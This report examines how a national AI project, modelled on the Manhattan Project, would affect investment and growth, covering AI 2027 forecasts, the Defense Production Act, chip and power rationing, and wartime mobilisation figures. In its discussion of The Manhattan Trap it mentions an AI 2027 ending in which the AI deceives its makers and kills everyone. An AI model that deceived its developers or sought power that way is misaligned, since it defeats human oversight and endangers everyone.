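# How national projects to build advanced AI would change investment and economic growth

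## What a national AI project would be, and why governments might start one

A national AI project is a state's effort to build the most advanced artificial intelligence, in which public officials direct the money, the computing power or the firms involved. It is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. As of December 2026 no government has openly taken over its leading AI laboratories for this purpose, but several forecasters expect one to do so before the end of the decade. Some expect the effort to grow into a mobilisation, in which the state deliberately shifts a large share of the economy's labour, factories and materials to one purpose. If they are right, the effort would change how much a country invests, how much its people can consume and how fast its economy grows.

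Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. People and governments consume most of it. The rest goes into capital, such as the factories, power plants, machines and chips that the economy will use to produce things in later years. A country's investment share is the part of its GDP that it spends on new capital. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, noted in 2024 in Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* that China had kept its investment share above 40% for two decades. The capital that AI depends on most is chips, which supply the computing power, or compute, that trains and runs AI systems. Engineers measure compute in individual operations (FLOP) or by the equivalent number of standard chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster behind GPT-4, OpenAI's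 leading model of 2023, had about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and he expected the largest clusters of 2026 to be a hundred times bigger.

### How AI progress could feed on itself

The case for moving quickly rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes rapid because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Progress comes from more compute and better algorithms, the methods that turn compute into ability. Until recently, people did all the work on algorithms. An AI system that can do part of that work speeds up the development of the next system, which can do more of it.

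The most detailed account of AI speeding up AI research is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. It measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The scenario's fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. That September, it runs 300,000 copies of a model better than any human researcher, at about 50 times human speed.

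Even in the scenario, there are limits to how much AI can speed up its own development. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working thirty times faster than a person, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster because experiments still take compute and additional coding brings diminishing returns. Algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress, so making algorithmic progress ten times faster makes overall progress only about five times faster. As AI does more of the research labour, compute becomes the scarce input. A government can help with that by buying chips, building power stations and deciding who gets the output, although it cannot produce research insights on demand.

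A state might think its security depends on building advanced AI first because even a short lead could bring a large military advantage. If AI makes algorithmic research 50 times faster, a two-month lead is worth more than eight years of research at the ordinary pace. In the scenario AI 2027, defence officials fear that a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack or undermine nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude in their own summary of AI 2027 that the race ends in a deal, a war or the effective surrender of whoever is behind.

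The value of a lead in AI depends heavily on how much is left to discover. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow that a progress multiplier of 100 might exhaust five to ten years' worth of possible improvements in 18 to 37 days, after which progress flattens. If that ceiling is low, the leader reaches it and the rival catches up, so being first is worth only what the leader manages to do in the meantime. No country has yet used a lead in AI to disarm another, so there are only scenarios and analogies to go on. A government might still act on the belief that such a lead would let it disarm a rival, even if that belief is false.

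### Who expects a project, and who wants one

Aschenbrenner gave the prediction its best-known form in June 2024, in "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He presented it as a forecast of what Washington would do, whether or not anyone liked it. In his scenario, models keep improving until a demonstration frightens officials, perhaps by showing that AI can help make a bioweapon or hack critical systems autonomously. A consensus then forms, and the government acts suddenly. He compared the speed to the spring of 2020, when Congress went within weeks from near-indifference about Covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP. By some point between late 2026 and 2028, he wrote, the leading laboratories would have merged more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would have moved to a secure site, and Congress would be paying trillions for chips and power. The project's head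 would have to mobilize the economy as if for war to make hundreds of millions of AI chips.

He argued that startups cannot protect their work from a determined foreign intelligence service, should not control what amounts to a weapon, and would, in racing one another, neglect safety problems that a single authority could pause to address. These reasons had little to do with a shortage of private money.

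Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 has held up well. In early results from one evaluator, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research directions are promising, on tasks with checkable answers. He also expected people in Washington to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the government needed a Manhattan Project for AI, and some were asking earlier. The laboratories have not merged, but his forecast runs to 2028, so its central prediction is unresolved.

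In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the proposal as a centralised, state-led effort that would coordinate private initiatives. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, echoed such calls in July 2025 and linked them to a revival of nuclear power.

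Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, from laboratory researchers to former special forces operators, about how a national project would work in practice. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) start from security. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and conclude that the United States has no lead until this changes. Key data-centre components come from China, and most advanced chips from Taiwan. Replacing those suppliers would take years, so a government that waits for proof that superintelligence is near will have to build with parts it does not trust. They want a new, secure data centre with a power supply on the gigawatt scale, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. They leave open whether the state would nationalise the laboratories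 or put them under contract. Much of their evidence is testimony from unnamed people, so it is hard to check, though it comes from inside the companies concerned.

AI 2027, unlike these, has China move first. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership, short of chips and about six months behind, begins to nationalise AI research. It gathers the best researchers into one collective, builds a giant data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of new chips there. The American government moves more slowly. In February 2027, after officials see what OpenBrain's newest model can do, the president considers nationalising the company. Advisers warn that this would destroy what makes the company productive, and the president settles for stricter security terms in a defence contract. These come too late to stop China from stealing the model, and the White House then adds military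 and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By August officials have a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial priorities, to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues assessed their own scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They judged that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They counted the chapter on China as a missed prediction. They disclaimed expertise on China, but thought they would probably have heard if Beijing had merged its AI projects.

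The same update gives a simple estimate of how near the feedback loop is, based on the date of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The estimate assumes that AI already speeds up those engineers by a factor *u*, and that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady interval. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that *u* is 2 today, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when *u* reaches 20. On those guesses, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

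Estimates of the starting value vary widely. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought too low, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 would make the forecast date only about a year later, whereas doubling every ten months instead of every five would make it almost two years later. The evidence for the doubling time comes largely from employees' impressions of their own productivity. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. All these dates are now based on the assumption that development goes as fast as the technology allows, so they don't predict what governments will do.

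### Who owns, who directs, who pays

People use "Manhattan Project" for arrangements that have little in common. The table separates them by ownership, direction and funding.

| Form | Who owns | Who directs | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated state programme | The state | The state | Taxpayers and the state's lenders | The original Manhattan Project; China in AI 2027 |
| State-directed industry | Private shareholders | The state sets goals, security rules and access to compute | Government contracts and private investors | The joint venture in Situational Awareness |
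| Subsidised private competition | Private shareholders | The companies | Mostly private investors, with public help on land, power and construction | The data centres on Army land that CSIS describes |

Most of the American proposals belong in the middle row, whatever they are called. Aschenbrenner compared his project to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect literal nationalisation, though he did not rule it out. The commission's recommendation, a state-led effort that coordinates private firms, also belongs there. Scott Alexander, a member of the AI 2027 team, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he expected governments to treat AI companies much as they treat uranium miners, without fully nationalising them.

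A national project's economic effects depend less on its legal form than on whether the state adds resources or only rearranges them. The Defense Production Act plan in AI 2027 raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50% without adding any chips. Such a merger could change who wins a race while leaving GDP, consumption and the investment share almost unchanged. Aschenbrenner's wartime footing would instead require diverting factories, power plants and workers from other uses. Either could happen without the other, but a government in a hurry would probably start with the merger because the chips already exist.

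### Whether it will happen, and whether it should

The history of electricity suggests that a technology as important as advanced AI need not end up in state hands. No modern army can fight without electricity, and it made the countries that had it far stronger. Yet private companies built and ran much of it, as they did with steel, explosives and computing. Governments were customers, and focused their secrecy on the last steps of production, where general inputs are turned into specific weapons. A foreign power with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception. If an AI model is more like electricity, and has little military value until someone connects it to confidential data and tools, then a defence ministry can secure the data and tools and leave the industry alone.

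Training an advanced AI model takes a cluster that costs billions, while adapting a finished model to a task has so far taken a few engineers a few months. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, avoids the cost of training. The weights therefore seem to be the main thing to guard, as enriched uranium is for a nuclear bomb, because in both cases the hard step comes early. This is a good argument for guards, vetting and secure data centres. It is a much weaker argument for government ownership of the companies, since a contract can impose the same protections, and it is no reason to spend a larger share of GDP on AI.

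A government may also act too late. If many companies and countries already have capable models and enough chips by the time officials become alarmed, seizing one laboratory gives it a short lead at most.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the advocates' premise but uses it to argue against a national project. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and China knows this, then China would see an American crash programme as preparation for its defeat and have a reason to attack or sabotage it before it succeeds. Both countries would also have a reason to rush ahead without checking whether they can control what they are building. AI 2027 depicts much of this. Chinese hawks press for action against Taiwan, the Pentagon drafts plans to strike Chinese data centres, and in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, the AI deceives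 its makers and kills everyone.

Aschenbrenner replies that a government with a secure lead can give up some of it to work on safety, which competing companies cannot, and can offer other countries a share of the benefits if they drop their own projects. This works if the lead is long enough to give some up. In AI 2027, theft shortens the lead to a few months.

The AI 2027 team has moved towards a bargain. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends, rather than predicts, that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader objected that the plan never considers the American government taking over the companies, and doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership of something so dangerous. If the reader is right, arms control could lead to state control as easily as a race could. The economic effects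 would be nearly opposite, since a treaty that limits compute holds investment down and a race drives it up.

Sceptics also doubt that a government would run such a project competently. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that every big change in information technology has brought calls for central management or public ownership, always for much the same reasons. The early history of the atomic bomb gives the sceptics some support. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the American committee ignored a British report of March 1941 that judged a bomb inevitable. The full effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner, who tells this story himself, has no great confidence that a government project would be competent,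 but he is confident that startups would be worse.

Events after December 1941 support the other side. Kwon and Jensen recall that the Army built whole cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years. They want it to build and protect data centres now, with reserve units for short surges of construction. Kwon helps run Army strategy, so enthusiasm for an Army role is to be expected. Their essay also gives one of the better reasons to doubt the analogy. They observe that the mathematics of AI is widely known, and that progress comes more from refinement, chips and scale across a large network of firms than from a secluded group of scientists. The Army's ability to build fast would carry over to that setting, but it is less clear that isolating the scientists would help, beyond keeping their secrets.

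### Late 2026

State ownership of AI became an ordinary political subject during 2026. In May, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in Singapore's *Business Times* for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. In early June, President Trump said the federal government might take equity in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that the leading companies each give American sovereign funds a 5% stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026) was still demanding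 a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs.

A 5% stake would be very different from any of the forms in the table. The public would get a share of the profits, but the companies would still decide what to build and private investors would still pay for it.

Relative to the size of the economy, private investment in AI is now clearly above the peak spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. Each took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, which Aschenbrenner converted to roughly $100 billion a year in today's economy. He put worldwide AI investment at $100 billion to $200 billion for 2024 and expected about $500 billion for 2026. The comparison is loose because his totals cover the whole world and the 0.4% covers only the United States. Private AI investment is also split among several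 competing companies, and a large share of the chips they buy serve customers rather than train models. A government could therefore create the largest AI project in history by combining existing spending, at first without increasing the total.

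## How a government moves factories, power, chips and workers to a new purpose

A government that wants to devote more of the economy to AI can quickly redirect existing resources, or it can pay for new factories and power stations, which usually take several years to build. In the United States, the main law for both is the Defense Production Act.

### The Defense Production Act, title by title

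Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Congress let four of the Act's seven titles lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four had allowed the president to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer and property loans. Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

Title I of the Defense Production Act covers priorities and allocations. Officials can require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders. The contract is rated either DX, for the few most urgent programmes, or DO. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before ordinary business. The company has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If a national AI project had a DX rating, its chip order would go to the front of Nvidia's queue, and Nvidia's cloud-computing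 customers would wait longer.

Allocation goes further by letting the president divide a material among all its users, including civilian ones. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting civilian buyers.

Title III of the Defense Production Act pays for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. That total is under 3% of the $500 billion that Aschenbrenner expected the world to invest in AI in 2026. The Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, including $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4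 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for munitions. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortage need an act of Congress, unless the president waives the rule in a national emergency. A large AI cluster costs billions, so a project that relied on Title III would probably begin with an emergency declaration.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets officials demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can also approve voluntary agreements, in which competitors coordinate production with protection from antitrust law. In June 2026 Trump found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing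 limited capacity, supply chains*. The Act requires that finding before companies can make such agreements. Trump was concerned about munitions, but the same process could let AI laboratories pool their compute without being forced to merge.

Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The latest extension, a single clause in a stopgap spending law, moved the date by ten weeks (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026). The Act had already lapsed in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place new rated orders under already rated contracts. With some exceptions, the stopgap law also bars the Defense Department from raising production rates or starting to produce items that Congress did not fund in 2026 or earlier.

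Congress may also narrow the Act. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would let the government control a material's civilian distribution for only one year, plus 180 days if the president reports that defence requires it. A chip factory takes longer than that to build, so under such a rule chip rationing would end before new supply arrived.

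### The case against wider use

In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises this flexibility, arguing that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention that both parties use to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. Biden used the Act for fire hoses and baby formula. The Trump administration has used it mainly for energy, drawing on $1 billion that Congress set aside in July 2025.

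Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has announced up to $425 million in funding under the act for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia. Several of the autumn announcements took place in districts or states with contested elections. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) adds plans for up to $150 million for oil refineries. Companies may receive less than the maximum amounts, and the utility in the transmission project expects $40 million.

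The spending supports Grabow's complaint, but a loose definition of defence also makes the Act easier to use for AI. Trump has already determined that transformers, transmission lines and conductors are essential to national defence, so the legal finding needed for a data centre's grid equipment is in place. Scale is the larger problem, since the transmission project should take two years and add about 290 megawatts, less than a third of what a single gigawatt data centre needs. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, credits the law with filling gaps in particular emergencies but finds that it has a mixed record of making lasting improvements to the defence industry.

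### Why priority ratings failed in 1942

Priority orders work well while few buyers have them. From 1940, American military buyers graded their orders from A-1 at the top to A-10. Every buyer wanted A-1, and soon so many orders had that grade that officials split it into ten, A-1-a to A-1-j. When too many orders had those grades as well, officials added AA and AAA above them.

Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel a month and buyers place top-rated orders for 150 tons. Because these orders all have the same rating, the mill can't use it to decide which 50 tons to leave unmade. Every lower-rated order waits indefinitely, perhaps including steel for a machine-tool plant that the top-rated buyers depend on.

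The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt created in January 1942 to run war industry, inherited this problem. In November it announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan. Each quarter the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission, the office for civilian supply and other claimants estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes would need. The Board cut these claims to fit expected output. Each claimant then divided its allotment among its main contractors, which passed shares on to their suppliers. A contractor that had used up its allotment could not order more metal.

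Planners could steer most war production through three metals because nearly every weapon contained them. They could measure all three by weight, and most of the supply came from mills under American control. The plan still did not operate fully until July 1943. It needed a bill of materials for every major product. Shortages then moved to components such as valves, bearings and electric motors, which the Board had to schedule separately.

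Some advocates of a national AI project take the Board as a model but emphasise only its less coercive side. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* rightly stresses that Roosevelt put business executives in charge, financed factories that private contractors ran, and did not nationalise the carmakers. But the Board also stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and decided who got metal.

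### Rationing chips, memory, transformers and turbines

A modern version of the plan would have to ration the few inputs that every large AI cluster needs. Chips are easier to ration than steel in one respect, because a handful of firms design nearly all of them and know their big customers. But much of the supply chain is outside the United States, where a Title I order has no direct force.

| Input | What planners would count | Main suppliers | Main difficulty |
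|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Silicon wafers, and capacity to package chips with memory | Nvidia and others design them; TSMC makes most of them, largely in Taiwan | The most important factories are abroad |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Memory stacks | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea; Micron of the United States | Two of the three suppliers are foreign |
| Large power transformers | Units and their electrical capacity | Many firms, mostly abroad | Makers build many units for one particular site |
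| Large gas turbines | Megawatts and delivery dates | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Long order books, and other power plants that need the same machines |

These inputs also have to arrive in the right proportions. The Hamiltonian Journal puts the power draw of modern AI processors at 700 to 1,200 watts each, so half a million of them need 350 to 600 megawatts before cooling. If a planner allots the chips without the transformers and turbines, the chips will sit unused. The War Production Board could move copper from one use to another, but transformers are harder to reallocate because one built for a particular substation may be the wrong voltage for the next.

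A planner in Washington would therefore have much more control over which American buyers receive finished chips than over how many chips exist. To get more chips from Taiwan or South Korea, the government would have to negotiate, offer money or threaten to withhold something. It could also refuse chips to less urgent users at home, such as advertising or video services. That would free compute for the project within months, but the country would lose whatever those services would have produced with the chips.

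### Taking property, and threatening to

Requisition lets a state take a factory or a stock of goods and pay compensation. The state gets the asset at once, but the people who know how to run it can leave. In the United States, requisition also needs a law that authorizes it. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that no statute allowed it. The Defense Production Act's requisition power lapsed the following year. Title I of the Act still lets the president allocate "facilities" as well as materials, but it is unclear whether that covers the plan in AI 2027 to give one company's data centres to a competitor.

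A government may get more from threatening to use such powers than from using them. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned 11 days later. The *Washington Post*, citing three anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials had discussed using the Act to press the board into taking Huang back. The Pentagon replied that the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the Act gives the president no say over a company's staff. But an official told the *Washington Post* that it could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work. The conflicting accounts leave it unclear what happened, but if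 the report is right, officials saw a law for increasing supply as a way to influence who runs the most important AI chip company.

### Guarantees, loans and shares

The policies that add capacity work mostly by shifting risk from private investors to the state. A purchase guarantee, in which the state promises to buy future output or sets a minimum price, lets a company raise money for a factory. The guarantee costs little at first, but taxpayers may end up paying for goods that nobody else wants. A loan helps a project that should earn enough to repay it, but fails if demand disappears. With an equity stake, the state puts money into a company in return for shares and takes part of the profit or loss. It may then become reluctant to regulate the company or buy from its competitors.

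The Defense Department combined these in a July 2025 deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares and guaranteed a floor price of $110 a kilogram for ten years. A month later, the government took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Almost none of that was new support, because the money came from grants that earlier programmes had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The deal therefore changed Intel's ownership far more than its budget for building. The House bill would set limits on equity investments under the Act.

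Large announcements about chip factories need similar care. In early December 2026, the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) celebrated the groundbreaking for what it called a massive expansion of TSMC's site in Arizona. TSMC said in March 2025 that it planned to invest a total of $165 billion there, but the plan covers many years and most of the money is private. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, so an expansion that starts now may produce few chips before the end of the decade.

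Part of that delay came from a shortage of skilled workers, which TSMC blamed in 2023 when it postponed production at the first factory and brought technicians from Taiwan. The American government has little direct power over labour. Even in the Second World War, Congress never conscripted civilians into factories, and the government relied on draft deferments, wage rules and limits on changing jobs. A project today would have to attract electricians and chip engineers with higher pay, train more of them or admit them from abroad. Only higher pay works quickly, and it takes workers from other construction.

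### Permits and federal land

A government can also shorten the wait before construction. The White House's executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (23 July 2025) aimed to speed up environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for their power supply, and to open federal land to them. Faster permitting costs the Treasury almost nothing and may save a project months or years. But states and local authorities control many of the other approvals, and projects still need equipment such as transformers. The Hamiltonian Journal reports waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in some places.

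The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, combines the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and federal scientific data into one AI platform for research. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the Hamiltonian Journal notes that it has no mechanism for coordinating industry on the necessary scale. The mission reorganises what the government already owns and does not redirect the much larger private data centres.

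### Controls at the border

Export controls keep scarce goods at home or away from a rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In principle, the chips that Chinese buyers would have bought go to American or allied data centres instead, but only if those data centres have the power to run them. Otherwise the manufacturer may sell fewer chips. Smuggling weakens the controls, and a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make its own.

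US policy on chip exports to China has also wavered. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and that summer it agreed to allow them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it said it would allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share. A government that earns money from exports has a reason to loosen the controls, even when it thinks of AI as a race. China has used export controls too, restricting rare earths that American factories need.

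A government could try to bring data centres home by taxing those that its companies build abroad. On 20 November 2026 Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *U.S. tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). This is a threat, and a new tax would normally need an act of Congress. The tax would bring data centres home only if the United States had spare sites, grid connections and workers for them. Where companies build abroad because they cannot get power at home, the tax could reduce the total compute that American companies own.

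### China's version

The Chinese state combines many of these instruments in what officials call the whole-nation system. The Communist Party chooses a technology and sets research institutes, state companies, banks and local governments to work on it. China built its first nuclear weapons and satellites this way. The current "new-type" version leaves more to markets and private companies, which matter far more in AI than they did in the nuclear programme.

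In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several fields, including integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. The recommendations set priorities for officials and lenders throughout the country, but they do not allocate money, and they cover much more than AI. Chinese regulators have also pressed companies to choose domestic chips over Nvidia's. This guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers and gives them money to expand, although AI developers may have less compute in the meantime.

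China's best-known financial commitment is a state venture capital fund that the country's planning agency announced in March 2025. The agency hoped to attract a trillion yuan ($138 billion) from local governments and private investors over the fund's 20-year life. Spread evenly, that would be about $7 billion a year, shared among AI, quantum computing, hydrogen energy and other fields. The fund may matter a good deal to young companies, but it is far too small to pay for a mobilisation.

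Local governments have lost money by taking part too eagerly. In 2017 a company called HSMC began building a chip factory in Wuhan with local government backing and a planned investment of 128 billion yuan. Its founders had little experience of making chips. The money ran out, the local government took over in 2020, and the company dismissed its remaining staff in 2021 without producing chips commercially.

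## How large and how fast past mobilisations were

The Manhattan Project cost less than 0.5% of US GDP in its most expensive year, while the whole American war effort took more than 40%. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI sometimes have the whole war effort in mind.

### A single programme and a war economy

Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, also puts peak spending on both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4% of GDP. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, use 0.8% for the Apollo years, but their figure covers all of NASA and may be a little high even for that. NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo, so if Apollo was 0.4% of GDP, NASA as a whole was about 0.6%. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.8% of today's GDP is about $244 billion a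 year.

A programme of that size can overrun badly without straining the economy. The first estimate for the atomic bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much, but it never took more than about 1% of federal spending in a year. Congressional leaders approved the money knowing almost nothing about what it was for.

Nobody could have hidden the war economy in the same way. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) gives military spending as a share of national income for each of the main powers.

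| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Britain | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Germany | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | – |
| Soviet Union | – | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Japan | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% |

The Soviet row uses 1937 prices because weapons became cheaper and food more expensive during the war, so wartime prices would make the burden look too small. The other rows use each year's prices. Harrison thinks Germany probably reached three quarters in 1944, shortly before its economy collapsed.

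The United States moved 31% of its national income to the war effort between 1941 and 1943, equivalent to adding more than three Manhattan Projects at their peak size every month for two years. Britain moved 38% between 1939 and 1941, and the Soviet Union moved 44% between 1940 and 1942.

These shares show how much a state can take from an economy, but not how much it can invest, because military spending covered soldiers' pay, food, fuel and ammunition as well as factories. A national AI project would spend most of its money on chips, buildings and power, so it would need a different mix of workers and materials even if it took the same share of GDP.

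Harrison also found that tight central planning doesn't explain which countries mobilised most. The Soviet Union reached 61% in 1942 amid administrative chaos. Japan centralised its economy thoroughly but reached a high share only in 1944, when it was already losing. Italy never exceeded 23%. Italy and Japan depended on imported fuel and materials, which the Allied blockade cut off. Britain relied on imports just as heavily, but it kept its sea routes open and had the transport and administration of a rich country. Neither the United States nor China makes everything its AI industry needs, so either government could fail to mobilise if it lost its foreign suppliers, even with complete authority at home.

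### What a production multiplier measures

A share of GDP is a poor guide to how quickly factories can deliver a particular product. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, compares yearly production multipliers before and after a sudden rise in demand. The multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so 1 means output is flat and 2 means it doubles every year. The last column below converts the multiplier after the rise in demand into the time output took to double.

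| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
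| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

American factories made 331 tanks in 1940 and 29,497 in 1943, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020). Output therefore grew 89-fold in three years, or by an average factor of 4.47 a year. Had it kept growing at the earlier rate of 2.57 times a year, factories would have made about 5,600 tanks in 1943. Actual output was about five times that.

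Tank output grew much faster than the average at first. It rose twelvefold in 1941, from 331 to 4,052 tanks, and then by about 2.7 times a year. The twelvefold increase was possible because 331 tanks was very few for an economy that made millions of cars. Output of any product can grow by a large multiple from a small base, but the multiple falls once the base is large.

Denain and Rivière therefore look at the change in the multiplier. In the cases they consider most comparable to a robot boom, the later multiplier ranged from 1.4 times the earlier one for Soviet tanks to 2.2 times for American fighters. Shells for Ukraine, at 1.7 times, may be the most useful case for a government that wants to produce more of something without putting its whole economy on a war footing.

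### Why American output rose so fast

The United States began with a lot of unused labour and machinery. About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, or one in ten if people on government work relief count as employed. Harrison notes that the country had far more idle capacity in 1938 than the other powers.

His output figures allow a rough estimate of how much this helped. Between 1939 and 1944, yearly American output grew by about $630 billion in 1990 prices and yearly military spending by about $665 billion, so growth covered almost all of the increase in military spending. In Britain it covered about two fifths, and in Germany, up to 1943, only about a fifth, so the British and German governments had to take most of what they needed from other uses.

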